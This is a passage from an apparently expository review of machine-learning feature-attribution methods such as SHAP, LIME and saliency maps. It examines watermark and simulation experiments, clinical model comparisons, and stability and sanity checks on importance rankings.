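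They trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. One version of the data had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. Another had it on half of each, so it carried no information. A third version had no watermarks. The AUCs show which networks relied on the mark:

| Training data | Tested with mark mostly on dogs | Tested with mark on half of each | Tested without marks |
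|---|---|---|---|
| Mark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Mark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No marks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to each test image, with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 2 with the mark and around 1 without it, for all three kinds of network. The mark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the mark had been a useful clue or an uninformative one in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

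They also reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values instead of low ones. The networks classified the images about as well as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the mark. A likely reason is that methods such as Integrated Gradients multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from a reference value. That value is usually zero, which means black on the original scale and white on the reversed one.

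A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In one version, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 on pictures where lightness carried no information. Four of the methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Only Deconvolution, which traces a network's activity back to the pixels, gave lightness extra importance just when the network had learned to use it, and it did so in both dark and bright pictures.

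Some of the highlights may still have described their networks accurately. A network trained without watermarks may still react to a watermark's edges, and its AUC did fall when the mark appeared mostly on dogs. Clark and colleagues also tested only one network design and didn't control how much information the animals themselves carried. But a developer wants to know whether the network relies on a highlighted watermark, and the maps helped very little with that, while the table of AUCs showed it directly.

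### The best case for recovery

Attributions do much better when researchers match each score to the quantity it estimates. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, illustrate why this matters with the outcome $Y = ZW + \text{noise}$. The features $Z$ and $W$ are independent, and a third feature, $Q$, is correlated with $Z$ but isn't part of the formula. If all three have variance 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the true importances are:

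| Quantity | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when only this feature is missing (LOCO) | 0.190 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the explained variance | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

The positive Shapley value for $Q$ isn't an error, because $Q$ helps to predict the outcome when $Z$ is missing.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated 48 such settings, 50 times each. They varied the sample size (200 or 1,000), the number of features (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs of features (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the shape of the relationship. They compared three boosted tree programs, a linear regression (elastic net) and two tabular foundation models. These foundation models are large networks, trained in advance on many tables, that predict new cases directly from labelled examples.

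When the relationship was linear or had a simple threshold, LOCO applied to the boosted trees and the foundation models identified 94% to 99% of the features in the formula. When the relationship consisted only of products of two features, LOCO identified 79% to 83% with those models and 37% with elastic net. Elastic net did well on the linear relationship, where it was also the most accurate predictor. Model class therefore mattered most when a model couldn't represent the relationship, which is consistent with the population view.

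Recovering the order of the features was harder. For curved relationships, the rank correlation with the true Shapley importances was about 0.8 for both the trees and the foundation models. Models that predicted better didn't always recover the importances better. The foundation models predicted the products more accurately than the trees on average, but with 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, they identified 67% and 57% of the features with a positive LOCO importance, compared with 75% for the trees.

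The test was easier in some ways because each method was given the correct number of features to select and all the features were normally distributed. Other recent simulations also show limits. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), intervals that should have contained the true importance 95% of the time did so only 77% and 70% of the time for two strongly correlated features. In *φ-Table* (2025), a linear summary based on the features with the highest SHAP values described a random forest well only where the forest's response was close to linear.

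### From association to cause

Even a score that correctly describes an association may not identify a cause. Clark and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a feature can become associated with an outcome. A mutation may cause a disease, a disease may alter an organ that appears on a scan, or a photographer who prefers to photograph dogs may put a watermark on the pictures. A model can use all three associations equally well, although the feature causes the outcome only in the first.

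Some attribution methods include causal assumptions. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) compares three kinds of Shapley value in a simulation where a gene affects the state of a disease. One kind, the asymmetric Shapley value, uses only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose a model's output equals the disease state $D$, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the gene $G$. Both variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 1 in the case being explained.

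| Rule | $G$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Asymmetric, assuming that $G$ affects $D$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric, assuming that $D$ affects $G$ | 0 | 1 |

The model and the data are the same in all four rows. The last two differ only in the assumed direction of the effect, which an analyst can't determine from the correlation. It's safe to assume that a disease doesn't change an inherited gene, but for many pairs of features, such as stress and sleep, the effect could run either way.

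Ragodos and colleagues recommend following up attributions with methods designed for causal questions. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that predict restaurant survival, then estimated those features' effects with causal forests, a version of random forests for treatment effects. Those estimates also depend on the assumption that no unrecorded factor influences both the feature and the restaurant's survival.

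## What clinical studies found when they changed the model

Nobody knows the true importance of each measurement in a hospital's records, so clinical researchers can't check importance scores against the true values as they could in a simulation. They can instead train several models on the same patients and compare the explanations, and doctors can judge whether a model's response to a measurement fits what they know about the disease.

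### Four models of death in intensive care

Stenwig and colleagues, whose study included the feverish patient, used American records from 2014 and 2015. They included adults who had spent at least 24 hours in intensive care, 10.2% of whom died in hospital. Most of the features came from APACHE IV, an established score for severity of illness. For each vital sign and blood test, the models received the "worst" value from the first 24 hours, the one furthest from a reference value.

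Besides the logistic regression, random forest and AdaBoost models, the researchers trained a naive Bayes model. For each feature, it compares how common a patient's value is among patients who died and among survivors, then multiplies the resulting ratios as if the features were independent.

| Model | AUC | Effect of a low temperature | Effect of a high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | Towards death | Towards survival |
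| AdaBoost | 0.863 | Towards death | Towards survival |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Towards death | Towards survival |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | Towards death | Towards death |

The leading features were broadly similar across the four models. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, ranked first in every model except AdaBoost, and age and mechanical ventilation ranked high in all four. Carbon dioxide pressure in the blood was a clear exception, as it mattered far more in naive Bayes than in the other three.

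Temperature was among the top twelve features in every model, but its effect differed. In three models, any temperature above about 36 °C favoured survival, whereas in naive Bayes only temperatures between about 35.5 and 38 °C did. The feverish patient's temperature of 40.6 °C was therefore the strongest factor for death in naive Bayes.

Medical theory supports naive Bayes here, although it was the least accurate model. But its formula may have produced the right answer almost regardless of what happened to patients with high fevers. For continuous features, the usual version fits one normal curve to the survivors and another to the patients who died. Suppose the survivors' temperatures have a mean of 37.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and those of the patients who died have a mean of 36.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A temperature $x$ then changes the log-odds of death by

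$$\ln\frac{0.8}{1.2} - \frac{(x-36.6)^2}{2 \times 1.2^2} + \frac{(x-37.0)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}.$$

This is −0.5 at 37.5 °C, 1.8 at 35 °C and 4.2 at 40.6 °C, so a fever of 40.6 °C multiplies the odds of death by about 64. The wider curve is always higher at both extremes. If only a handful of patients had such fevers, the model would predict a high risk of death for them even if they had all survived.

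Agreement among the other three models is also hard to interpret. The logistic regression couldn't treat both extremes as dangerous because it had a single slope for temperature, but the random forest and AdaBoost could have. They may have agreed with it because the data used each patient's worst values. A patient whose worst temperature was 39 °C had no equally extreme low reading that day, so a high value partly indicates the absence of severe cold. The association between high temperature and survival could then be real in these records even if fever doesn't protect patients.

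A second patient, patient B, died in hospital, as all four models predicted. The patient had a low white blood cell count. After age, this was the strongest factor favouring survival in the logistic regression, but in AdaBoost it pushed the prediction towards death. The logistic regression associated high counts with death, and because it fits a single slope, low counts raised its predicted chance of survival. AdaBoost and the random forest better reflected the danger of a low count. In naive Bayes, a high level of bilirubin, which the liver normally clears from the blood, decided the prediction by itself. Stenwig and colleagues consider this too little information for a meaningful judgement about a patient.

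None of the four models gave reliable probabilities. When the random forest predicted a 60% risk of death, only about 30% of patients died. Nearly all of AdaBoost's predictions lay between 0.48 and 0.51, although it ranked patients well. Stenwig and colleagues left the models uncorrected to make these differences visible. They warned that the sizes of SHAP values can't be compared across models, because a value of 0.01 would be a third of the range of most AdaBoost predictions but negligible in the random forest. They therefore compared the order of the features and the shapes of the plots.

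The SHAP calculation also varied between models. The SHAP values for the logistic regression came from a version that assumes features are correlated, which can shift importance between related measurements. Those for naive Bayes came from an approximation based on 1,000 samples. Some of the smaller differences between the models may come from these choices.

### Agreement on rank, direction and shape

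Temperature could rank high in all four models and still have opposite effects because the usual importance score averages the sizes of SHAP values and ignores their signs. Suppose a feature takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and three models add its effect to those of other features:

| Effect in the model | SHAP values | Average size | Correlation with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
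| $x$ | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| $-x$ | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 1.2 | −1 |
| $x^2 - 2$ | 2, −1, −2, −1, 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

This feature ranks first in all three models if every other feature has an average size of 1 or less. But a high value raises the output in the first model and lowers it in the second, and in the third, very high and very low values both raise it.

Based on the last column, a simple check is to correlate two models' SHAP values for each feature across the same patients. A correlation near 1 means the feature's effect has a similar direction and shape in both models. Differences in scale, like AdaBoost's, don't affect the correlation. Most clinical comparisons report only feature ranks, so they could miss a disagreement like the one about fever.

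### Recovery after stroke and risk of heart attack

A study of stroke recovery was more reassuring. Researchers trained a boosted tree model, a neural network and three versions of logistic regression on data from 314 patients to predict who would be dead or significantly disabled after three months. The AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.82. Age and initial stroke severity were consistently among the most important features, which agrees with earlier research, but the order of the less important features differed somewhat between models.

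The researchers scored each model class with a different method: coefficients for the regressions, SHAP for the trees, and for the network a method that passes the prediction backwards through the layers. Changing the method would normally make the scores differ more, so the agreement on the leading features is more convincing. However, the differences further down the list can't be attributed to the model class, because the method changed with it. The task was also easy, with only seven features and little correlation among them. The researchers compared only the sizes of the scores, so the results don't show whether each feature had the same direction in every model.

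*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) found less agreement among models of heart attack. The study used four models to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from those who hadn't, based on ten features of 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and the boosting method LightGBM, and they had similar accuracy.

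Body mass index ranked third by SHAP importance in LightGBM, seventh in the support vector machine and last in the other two models. Salih and colleagues write that all four models agreed on the top three features, which can't be right given these rankings. The lower ranks mean little in the decision tree because five of the ten features had scores close to zero.

For one participant, they also compared the direction of each feature's effect, using LIME:

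| Feature | Decision tree | LightGBM | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption | Against | Against | Towards | Towards |
| Body mass index | Against | Towards | Against | Against |
| Deprivation of the home area | Against | Towards | Against | Against |

"Towards" means the feature raised the predicted chance of a heart attack. For alcohol, the two tree-based models differ from the other two, but for body mass index and deprivation, LightGBM differs from the other three, including the other tree-based model. The example covers only one person, the models gave that person different probabilities, and LIME's random sampling adds noise. It still shows that someone asking whether their weight had raised their predicted risk could get opposite answers from models of similar accuracy.

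### Changing the method or the training rule

Importance scores can differ as much when the model stays the same and only the scoring method changes. In *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues fitted one logistic regression with 50 features to Dutch primary care records. It predicted which of 289,082 patients aged 60 or over would die within 90 days of visiting their doctor, with an AUC of 0.78. They ranked the features separately by coefficient, permutation importance and SHAP.

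The three top-five lists contained nine different features, and only two appeared in all three. Recent use of goserelin, a hormone drug for cancer, ranked 45th by coefficient, 27th by permutation importance and 4th by SHAP. Markus and colleagues warn against treating any of the leading features as risk factors. *Challenges of Estimating Global Feature Importance in Real-World Health Care Data* (2023) also calls for guidance on what to do when methods disagree.

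The use of accuracy to measure permutation importance may explain part of the disagreement. Only 1.9% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be 98.1% accurate. Shuffling a feature changes the accuracy only if it moves some patients across the threshold between predicted survival and predicted death, and few patients are likely to be near that threshold. A feature could therefore help rank patients by risk and still have a permutation importance close to zero.

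Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, kept the model class and the SHAP algorithm fixed and changed the training rule. They first trained ordinary models, then retrained them under a constraint that pushed the rates of true and false positives to be equal for Black and non-Black people. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's importances before and after:

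| Model | Urinary infection in children | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Bleeding on anticoagulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The logistic regression's feature ranking barely changed under the constraint, while the neural network's changed most. But the constrained network had almost stopped predicting infection. The share of urinary infections it detected fell from 53% to 1%, so its two rankings come from models that weren't equally useful.

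The high figures for bleeding also need caution. The precision, recall and accuracy reported for the logistic regression imply that about half of the 15,959 test cases were bleeds, but only about 560 patients in the whole cohort had one. Most of the bleeds in the test set must therefore have been repeated or artificial, which could make the models look more accurate and their rankings more stable than they would be on new patients.

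Anderson and Visweswaran also describe some rankings as significantly different when the evidence doesn't support this. They test the hypothesis that two rankings are unrelated, and if they can't reject it, they count the rankings as significantly different. By this rule, even two rankings of seven features with a correlation of 0.93 count as significantly different. The correlations are a better measure of how much the rankings differ.

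### The dispute over ECMO-PAL

Many clinical papers explain only one model. ECMO-PAL, for example, is a neural network that predicts whether patients will survive treatment with a machine that pumps and oxygenates their blood outside the body. It was 72.7% accurate on validation patients, compared with 61.1% for SAVE, an older score. Its developers used SHAP to show how each feature affected the predictions.

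Valiente Fernández and colleagues (2023) criticised this use of SHAP in a letter, *SHAP model explainability in ECMO–PAL mortality prediction*. They emphasised that data science includes the plots that display results as well as the statistical tools. They presented LIME as a way to explain why a particular patient had an outcome, and SHAP as a way to show how features affect predictions overall. Stephens, Šeman and Hodgson (2023) replied for the developers in *SHAP Model Explainability in ECMO*, and directed researchers who want the data to the international registry that holds them.

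The critics distinguish too sharply between the two methods, because SHAP also starts from a single patient, and its overall picture comes from combining many patients' values. SHAP values from one network, however clearly plotted, also can't show whether another model of similar accuracy would rely on the same features. Researchers with access to the registry could find out by training a different kind of model on the same patients and comparing the direction and shape of each feature's effect in the two models.

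### Agreement between models as evidence of a real signal

Some researchers compare feature importances across models and treat agreement as evidence about patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026) compares ten kinds of model trained on data from 197 patients to predict poor pain relief after abdominal surgery. The rank correlations between the models' importances ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, and early pain scores dominated in nearly every model. Wang, Jian and Wu conclude that these features are robust clinical signals and not artefacts of one modelling approach.

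In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, Bamodu, Nezam and Chung (2026) used three tree ensembles to distinguish cancer from benign lumps, based on 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast samples. The correlations between the models' feature importance rankings were 0.67, 0.82 and 0.86. Bamodu and colleagues argue that features that stay important across several algorithms are more likely to reflect genuine biology.

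The argument is partly right. If a feature ranks high in one model and low in nine others, its high rank probably depends on that model, and agreement makes this explanation less likely. But agreement can't expose an error that all the models share. Let the score of feature $j$ in model $m$ be

$$s_{mj} = t_j + u_j + e_{mj},$$

where $t_j$ is the quantity the researcher wants to know, $u_j$ is an error common to all the models, and $e_{mj}$ is an error specific to one model. Suppose the three parts are independent and vary across features with variances of 1, 3 and 1. Two models' scores then have a correlation of $(1+3)/5 = 0.8$, but each model's correlation with the truth is only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. Averaging the scores of any number of models would remove only the last part, and the correlation with the truth could never exceed 0.5.

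All ten pain models learned from the same 197 patients, so a chance pattern in that sample could raise a feature's score in every model. Confounding can also cause models to share an error. For example, several models of pneumonia deaths all learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

Overlapping features can also make agreement look stronger. The pain models received the pain scores at four and eight hours, the average of the two scores, the difference between the two, the square of the four-hour score, and the four-hour score multiplied by the type of drug. If two models agreed only that these six features outrank 13 others, and ordered the features within each group at random, their rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.65. Most of the reported agreement could therefore reflect the single finding that early pain predicts the outcome.

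Wang and colleagues removed the average, the difference and the square to test whether the result depended on the overlap. The AUC of their AdaBoost model fell only from 0.790 to 0.755, and the new feature ranking had a correlation of 0.782 with the old one, so the predictive value of early pain didn't depend on the extra columns. Their attribution method was weaker. They call it inspired by SHAP, but it replaces one feature's value at random and records the change in predicted risk, without averaging over groups of features as SHAP does. It can therefore change the average pain score without changing the two original scores, which produces values that no real patient could have together.

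The breast measurements overlap too. Among benign samples, the average "worst" radius of the nuclei (the mean of the three largest) was 13.4. A circle of that radius has a perimeter of 84 and an area of 562, and the reported averages were 87 and 559. Radius, perimeter and area therefore measure nearly the same thing, the size of the nuclei. Perimeter and area ranked in the top three in all three models, which is good evidence that the models used size, but not that perimeter matters more than radius.

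The reported correlations cover only the 15 features that ranked highest in XGBoost, so they leave out the features that the random forest ranked sixth and seventh. They also appear to be ordinary correlations of the features' ranks among all 30. Spearman's formula requires ranking the 15 features afresh, which gives 0.78, 0.83 and 0.90 instead of the reported 0.67, 0.82 and 0.86.

A more important limit is that all three models in the comparison of explanations were tree ensembles. Bamodu and colleagues trained eight models, and logistic regression was the most accurate on the test set, with two errors in 114 cases compared with five for XGBoost. But they left it out of the comparison, so they didn't test whether the ranking held outside tree ensembles. Their better evidence, independent of the models, is that pathologists already look for large, irregular nuclei when they diagnose cancer.

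Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction*, show how the choice of features can make two models agree. They studied 375 heart attack patients and divided the level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, by LVEF, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. This ratio ranked first in both XGBoost and CatBoost, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.978. Both are boosting methods, and neither model received NT-proBNP or LVEF as a separate feature, so the models could use the marker only through the ratio.

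In a direct comparison, the ratio predicted a high burden of coronary disease with an AUC of 0.783, and the blood marker alone with 0.780. This difference could easily be due to chance, so Li and colleagues describe the ratio as comparable to the marker, not superior to it.

In the pain study, the most revealing test changed the definition of poor pain relief instead of the model. Wang and colleagues had counted relief as poor if a patient reported a pain score of at least 4 during activity after 24 hours or had received extra painkillers, and 115 of the 197 patients met this definition. When they counted only the pain score, the number fell to 47. The other 68 patients had qualified only because they received extra painkillers.

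With the stricter outcome, AdaBoost's AUC fell from 0.799 to 0.566, and the correlation between the old and new importance rankings was −0.086. Doctors give extra painkillers to patients who report pain, so the original models may have been predicting the doctors' response to the early scores. The records didn't include the times of the extra doses, so some patients may have received them before the eight-hour score. Wang and colleagues defend the combined outcome as closer to clinical practice, which is a fair reason to predict it. But the leading features depended heavily on this choice, and the agreement among the ten models did not reveal that.

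The type of painkiller contributed much less to the models' predictions than the early pain scores did, possibly because those scores already reflected some of its effect. Yet unlike the models' leading features, it remained associated with the outcome under both definitions. Among matched patients, poor relief was more common with tilidine than with oxycodone by the original definition (67.1% against 50.6%) and by the stricter one (34.6% against 12.8%). Doctors hadn't assigned the drugs at random, so the difference may not be an effect of the drug.

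## What stability tests can and cannot show

In the pain study, ten models agreed on a ranking, but that ranking depended on how the researchers had defined the outcome. Researchers also check rankings by changing one step of an analysis and comparing the importance scores before and after. These tests usually use only one model class, unlike the reliability score, which is calculated across models.

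| What the researcher changes | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| The explainer's random draws, with the model fixed | The software used too few draws to compute the scores precisely |
| The sample of cases | There are too few cases to settle the ranking, or several features can replace each other |
| The random seed used in training | The data and the training method don't determine the explanation |
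| The share of positive cases in training | The scores depend on how the researcher built the training set, or on the output scale |
| The hospital or the period | The patients, their treatment or the record-keeping differ |
| The model's weights or the outcome labels, replaced at random | The scores don't depend on what the model learned |

A ranking fails the randomisation test by staying the same, and fails any of the others by changing.

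### Rerunning the explainer

Permutation importance, LIME and most SHAP software use random draws, so a second run on the same model can give a different ranking. More draws make the order more certain. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the gap between the top two features is about 2.2 standard errors after 30 shuffles. With 100 shuffles, it would be about four if the averages stayed the same.

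In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) use this kind of calculation to limit the probability of ranking errors. For scores already computed, they test whether the gaps between the highest-ranked features are too large to be sampling noise. They also provide algorithms that keep sampling until they can identify the top $K$ features with a probability of error below a limit the analyst sets, such as 5%. The methods work for both SHAP and LIME.

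The guarantee is that the ranking matches the one the explainer would return for this model with unlimited draws. It doesn't cover a model trained on other patients or with another seed, so a ranking with a 95% guarantee can still change when the analyst retrains the model.

### A bootstrap test step by step

A study of children with pneumonia shows how researchers test a ranking by resampling. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, used the records of 206 children in three Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. The best of their nine models was a support vector machine with an AUC of 0.97. They tested its SHAP ranking as follows:

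1. Take the 165 training cases and draw 165 from them at random with replacement. Some children appear several times and others not at all, so a resample contains about 104 different children on average.
2. Compute the model's SHAP values for the resample.
3. Average the size of each feature's values and rank the features.
4. Repeat this for 100 resamples.
5. Call a feature stable if it is in the top ten in at least 90 resamples, its average size has a standard deviation below 30% of its mean, and its effect has the same direction in at least 85% of resamples.

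Five features passed easily: C-reactive protein, lactate dehydrogenase, neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, neutrophil percentage, and respiratory distress. Each was in the top five in 98 to 100 resamples. Their standard deviations were 12% to 18% of the mean, and their directions agreed in 94% to 99% of resamples.

How much resampling shows depends on whether the model is refit each time. Coppola and colleagues describe computing SHAP values for each resample, but they don't mention refitting the model. If the model stayed the same, the test shows only whether its average scores would rank the features in the same order for a slightly different group of children. The analyst has to refit the model on each resample to find out whether another sample would have produced a different model. The Rashomon Importance Distribution goes further by finding all the good models for each resample.

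Refitted models can still reflect chance patterns in the original sample, because every resample is drawn from it. Suppose a feature has no effect, but by chance its regression coefficient in the original sample is two standard errors above zero. The coefficients from refitted models will cluster around that estimate rather than zero, so about 98% of them will be positive. By the same reasoning, a feature with no effect would reach 85% agreement on direction in about 30% of studies. The limit on variation is much stricter, because the standard deviation of the refitted coefficients falls below 30% of their mean only if the original estimate is more than about three standard errors from zero.

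A feature can also be stable because it helped determine the outcome. The Italian doctors generally followed guidelines that recommend oxygen for low blood oxygen or marked respiratory distress. Respiratory distress should therefore predict oxygen treatment in nearly every resample, whatever the biology of the infection.

### Refitting the model on each resample

*Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value* (Xiong, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports on 487 patients followed after reconstruction of a knee ligament, 64 of whom injured that ligament again or tore the one in the other knee. The researchers refitted a random forest and a logistic regression with 30 features on each of 500 resamples, and recorded which three features had the largest average SHAP values. A feature picked at random would be in the top three 10% of the time.

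| Feature | Random forest, share of resamples in top three | Logistic regression, share of resamples in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of movement | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| Depressive symptoms | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| Hamstring strength relative to the other leg | 71.6% | not in the leading three |
| Loading rate (how fast force builds up when the foot lands) | not in the leading three | 68.4% |

These percentages are lower than in the pneumonia study, but the test was harder. Loading rate ranked third in the logistic regression and stayed in the top three in more than two thirds of resamples, but it wasn't in the random forest's top five. The two models predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 0.739 and 0.722. Resampling within one model class can't reveal such a difference in ranking between models.

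Other results from the study cast doubt on loading rate. Injured and uninjured patients had similar average rates (43.9 and 45.5 body weights per second, p = 0.329), and the logistic regression's AUC rose slightly, from 0.742 to 0.752, when Xiong and colleagues removed all the walking measurements. Loading rate may be a suppressor, or it may reflect a chance pattern in these 487 patients that also appeared in most resamples. Chance patterns are likely with only about two injuries per feature.

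Cross-validation can test stability with less effort. In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, Syed, Taha and colleagues (2026) predicted diabetes in two public datasets, one of 2,000 people from Frankfurt and one of 768 Pima Indians. They computed SHAP values in each of five cross-validation folds and compared the order of the top five features between folds. The average Kendall correlation was 0.92 for the Frankfurt data and 0.88 for the Pima data.

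Kendall's correlation falls from 1 to 0.8 when two neighbours in a list of five swap places. If four folds gave the same order and the fifth swapped one pair, four of the ten comparisons would be 0.8 and the average would be 0.92. If two folds had the same swap, the average would be 0.88. The reported figures are therefore consistent with very small changes in the ranking. Syed and colleagues conclude that the risk factors are robust to variations in training data, but their test varied the data only a little. Each training set leaves out a different fifth of the cases, so any two share three quarters of their cases.

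### New seeds and individual risk estimates

Resampling combines the effect of new data with any randomness in training. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) separates the two. Miller and Blume trained each model 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on the same sample with different seeds, and compared the predicted risks for the same people. They measured predictions, not importance scores, but a patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. If a new seed raises the patient's predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.50 and the average stays the same, the sum of the SHAP values must rise by 0.10.

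In a simulation, they measured the range that held the middle 95% of predictions for each person. For people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5, the average widths were:

| Model | New samples of 500 | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds, one sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 0.407 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.107 |
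| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 |

All four models had similar average accuracy, but with 500 training cases, the larger network could give the same person risks almost 50 percentage points apart. Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect as comparable to that of new data, but in the table it is only a little over a quarter as large. Logistic regression isn't always stable. In the second row, with squares and products added, it varied slightly more than the smaller network, so its stability in the first row comes from having few coefficients to estimate.

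The same pattern appeared in GUSTO-I, a large trial of treatments for heart attack in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. A logistic regression with nine coefficients was consistently more stable than a neural network with 34,381. The network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Many of these patients were far above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so their predicted risk could change a lot without changing the decision. A doctor who only needs to decide whether to treat could tolerate this, but one who wants to know why a patient's risk is 30% and not 50% would get different answers from different random seeds.

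Stable predictions don't guarantee stable attributions either, as the earlier example of $x_1$ and $6x_1 - 5x_2$ showed.

### Changing the class balance

When a disease is rare, researchers often train on a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, tested how much this balancing affects explanations. Their British primary care records covered about 1.4 million people, 0.6% of whom had lung cancer. They trained XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network on same-sized samples, with the share of cancers ranging from 50% down to the original 0.6%. For each of 100 test patients, they compared the ten most important features with those from the same type of model trained on the balanced sample.

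They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, and a version of Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement. Both measures fell as cancers became rarer, for LIME as well as SHAP. At the original share of cancers, rank agreement was below 10% for all three models.

That figure may overstate the disagreement. Suppose a new feature enters at the top of a ten-feature list, pushing nine others down one place and the tenth off the list. The old and new lists share nine of eleven features, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.82, but their rank agreement is zero because no shared feature keeps its position. Rai and colleagues also don't report how well two models trained on different balanced samples agree, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from class balance and how much would appear after any retraining.

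Changing the balance also changed the number of cancers in the training sample. A balanced sample that used all 6,730 cancers in the training data would contain 13,460 people, but a sample of that size at the original rate would contain only about 80 cancers. The models may have learned different patterns at the original rate because they were trained on so few cases. This would fit the behaviour of XGBoost, whose predicted risk rose steadily with age after balanced training but moved erratically at the original rate. The random forest's AUC stayed high throughout and its predicted risk still generally rose with age, but its feature rankings also changed.

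The other change was in the output scale, because the SHAP values explained probabilities. A symptom that triples the odds of cancer raises a risk of 50% to 75%, but a risk of 0.6% to only 1.8%. For one patient, the SHAP value of smoking in XGBoost was 0.16 with the balanced training data and 0.05 with the original data, but some decrease would be expected even if the model had learned the same effect of smoking from both. In a correctly specified logistic regression, changing the share of cancers in a large training sample changes only the constant, so attributions measured in log-odds would stay the same. Repeating the test in log-odds, with the same number of cancers in every sample, would show how much of the instability remains.

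### Another period or another hospital

A ranking may also change when the model is applied to new patients. Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur (2026), in *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*, trained models on patients admitted to a Mongolian hospital with infections in 2022 and 2023, and tested them on 1,612 patients from 2024. The models predicted how many levels a patient's condition would improve between admission and discharge. The SHAP rankings for the two periods had a correlation of 0.991, which Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur interpret as evidence of "persistent structural relationships".

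But the model could hardly predict recovery. Its weighted kappa was 0.113, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect prediction. A simpler version that predicted only whether patients improved had an AUC of 0.512. The ranking was stable because the comparison apparently applied one fitted model to both groups. In a linear model, for example, the slopes would be the same in both periods, so the ranking could change only if the spread of the features changed.

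Condition on admission ranked first in every bootstrap resample, partly because it limits how much a patient can improve. A patient admitted in the mildest condition can't improve at all, while one admitted in critical condition can improve by three levels. Month of admission and age came next, yet shuffling either made the predictions slightly better. Surgery at admission had an average SHAP value of zero to five decimal places but still reached the top ten in 45% of resamples, because the model had so few features.

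A more demanding test would train a second model on the new patients and compare the two rankings. In the diabetes study, which allows such a comparison, glucose and body mass index ranked first and second in both datasets, but third place went to a family history score in the Frankfurt data and to insulin in the Pima data. The high correlations between folds within each dataset did not reveal this difference.

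### Randomising weights and labels

A method that ranked features alphabetically would pass every test described so far, even though it ignores the model. To detect such a method, researchers destroy what the model has learned and check whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), the best-known early work, tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image model's prediction. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Another trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which the network could only memorise. The maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector.

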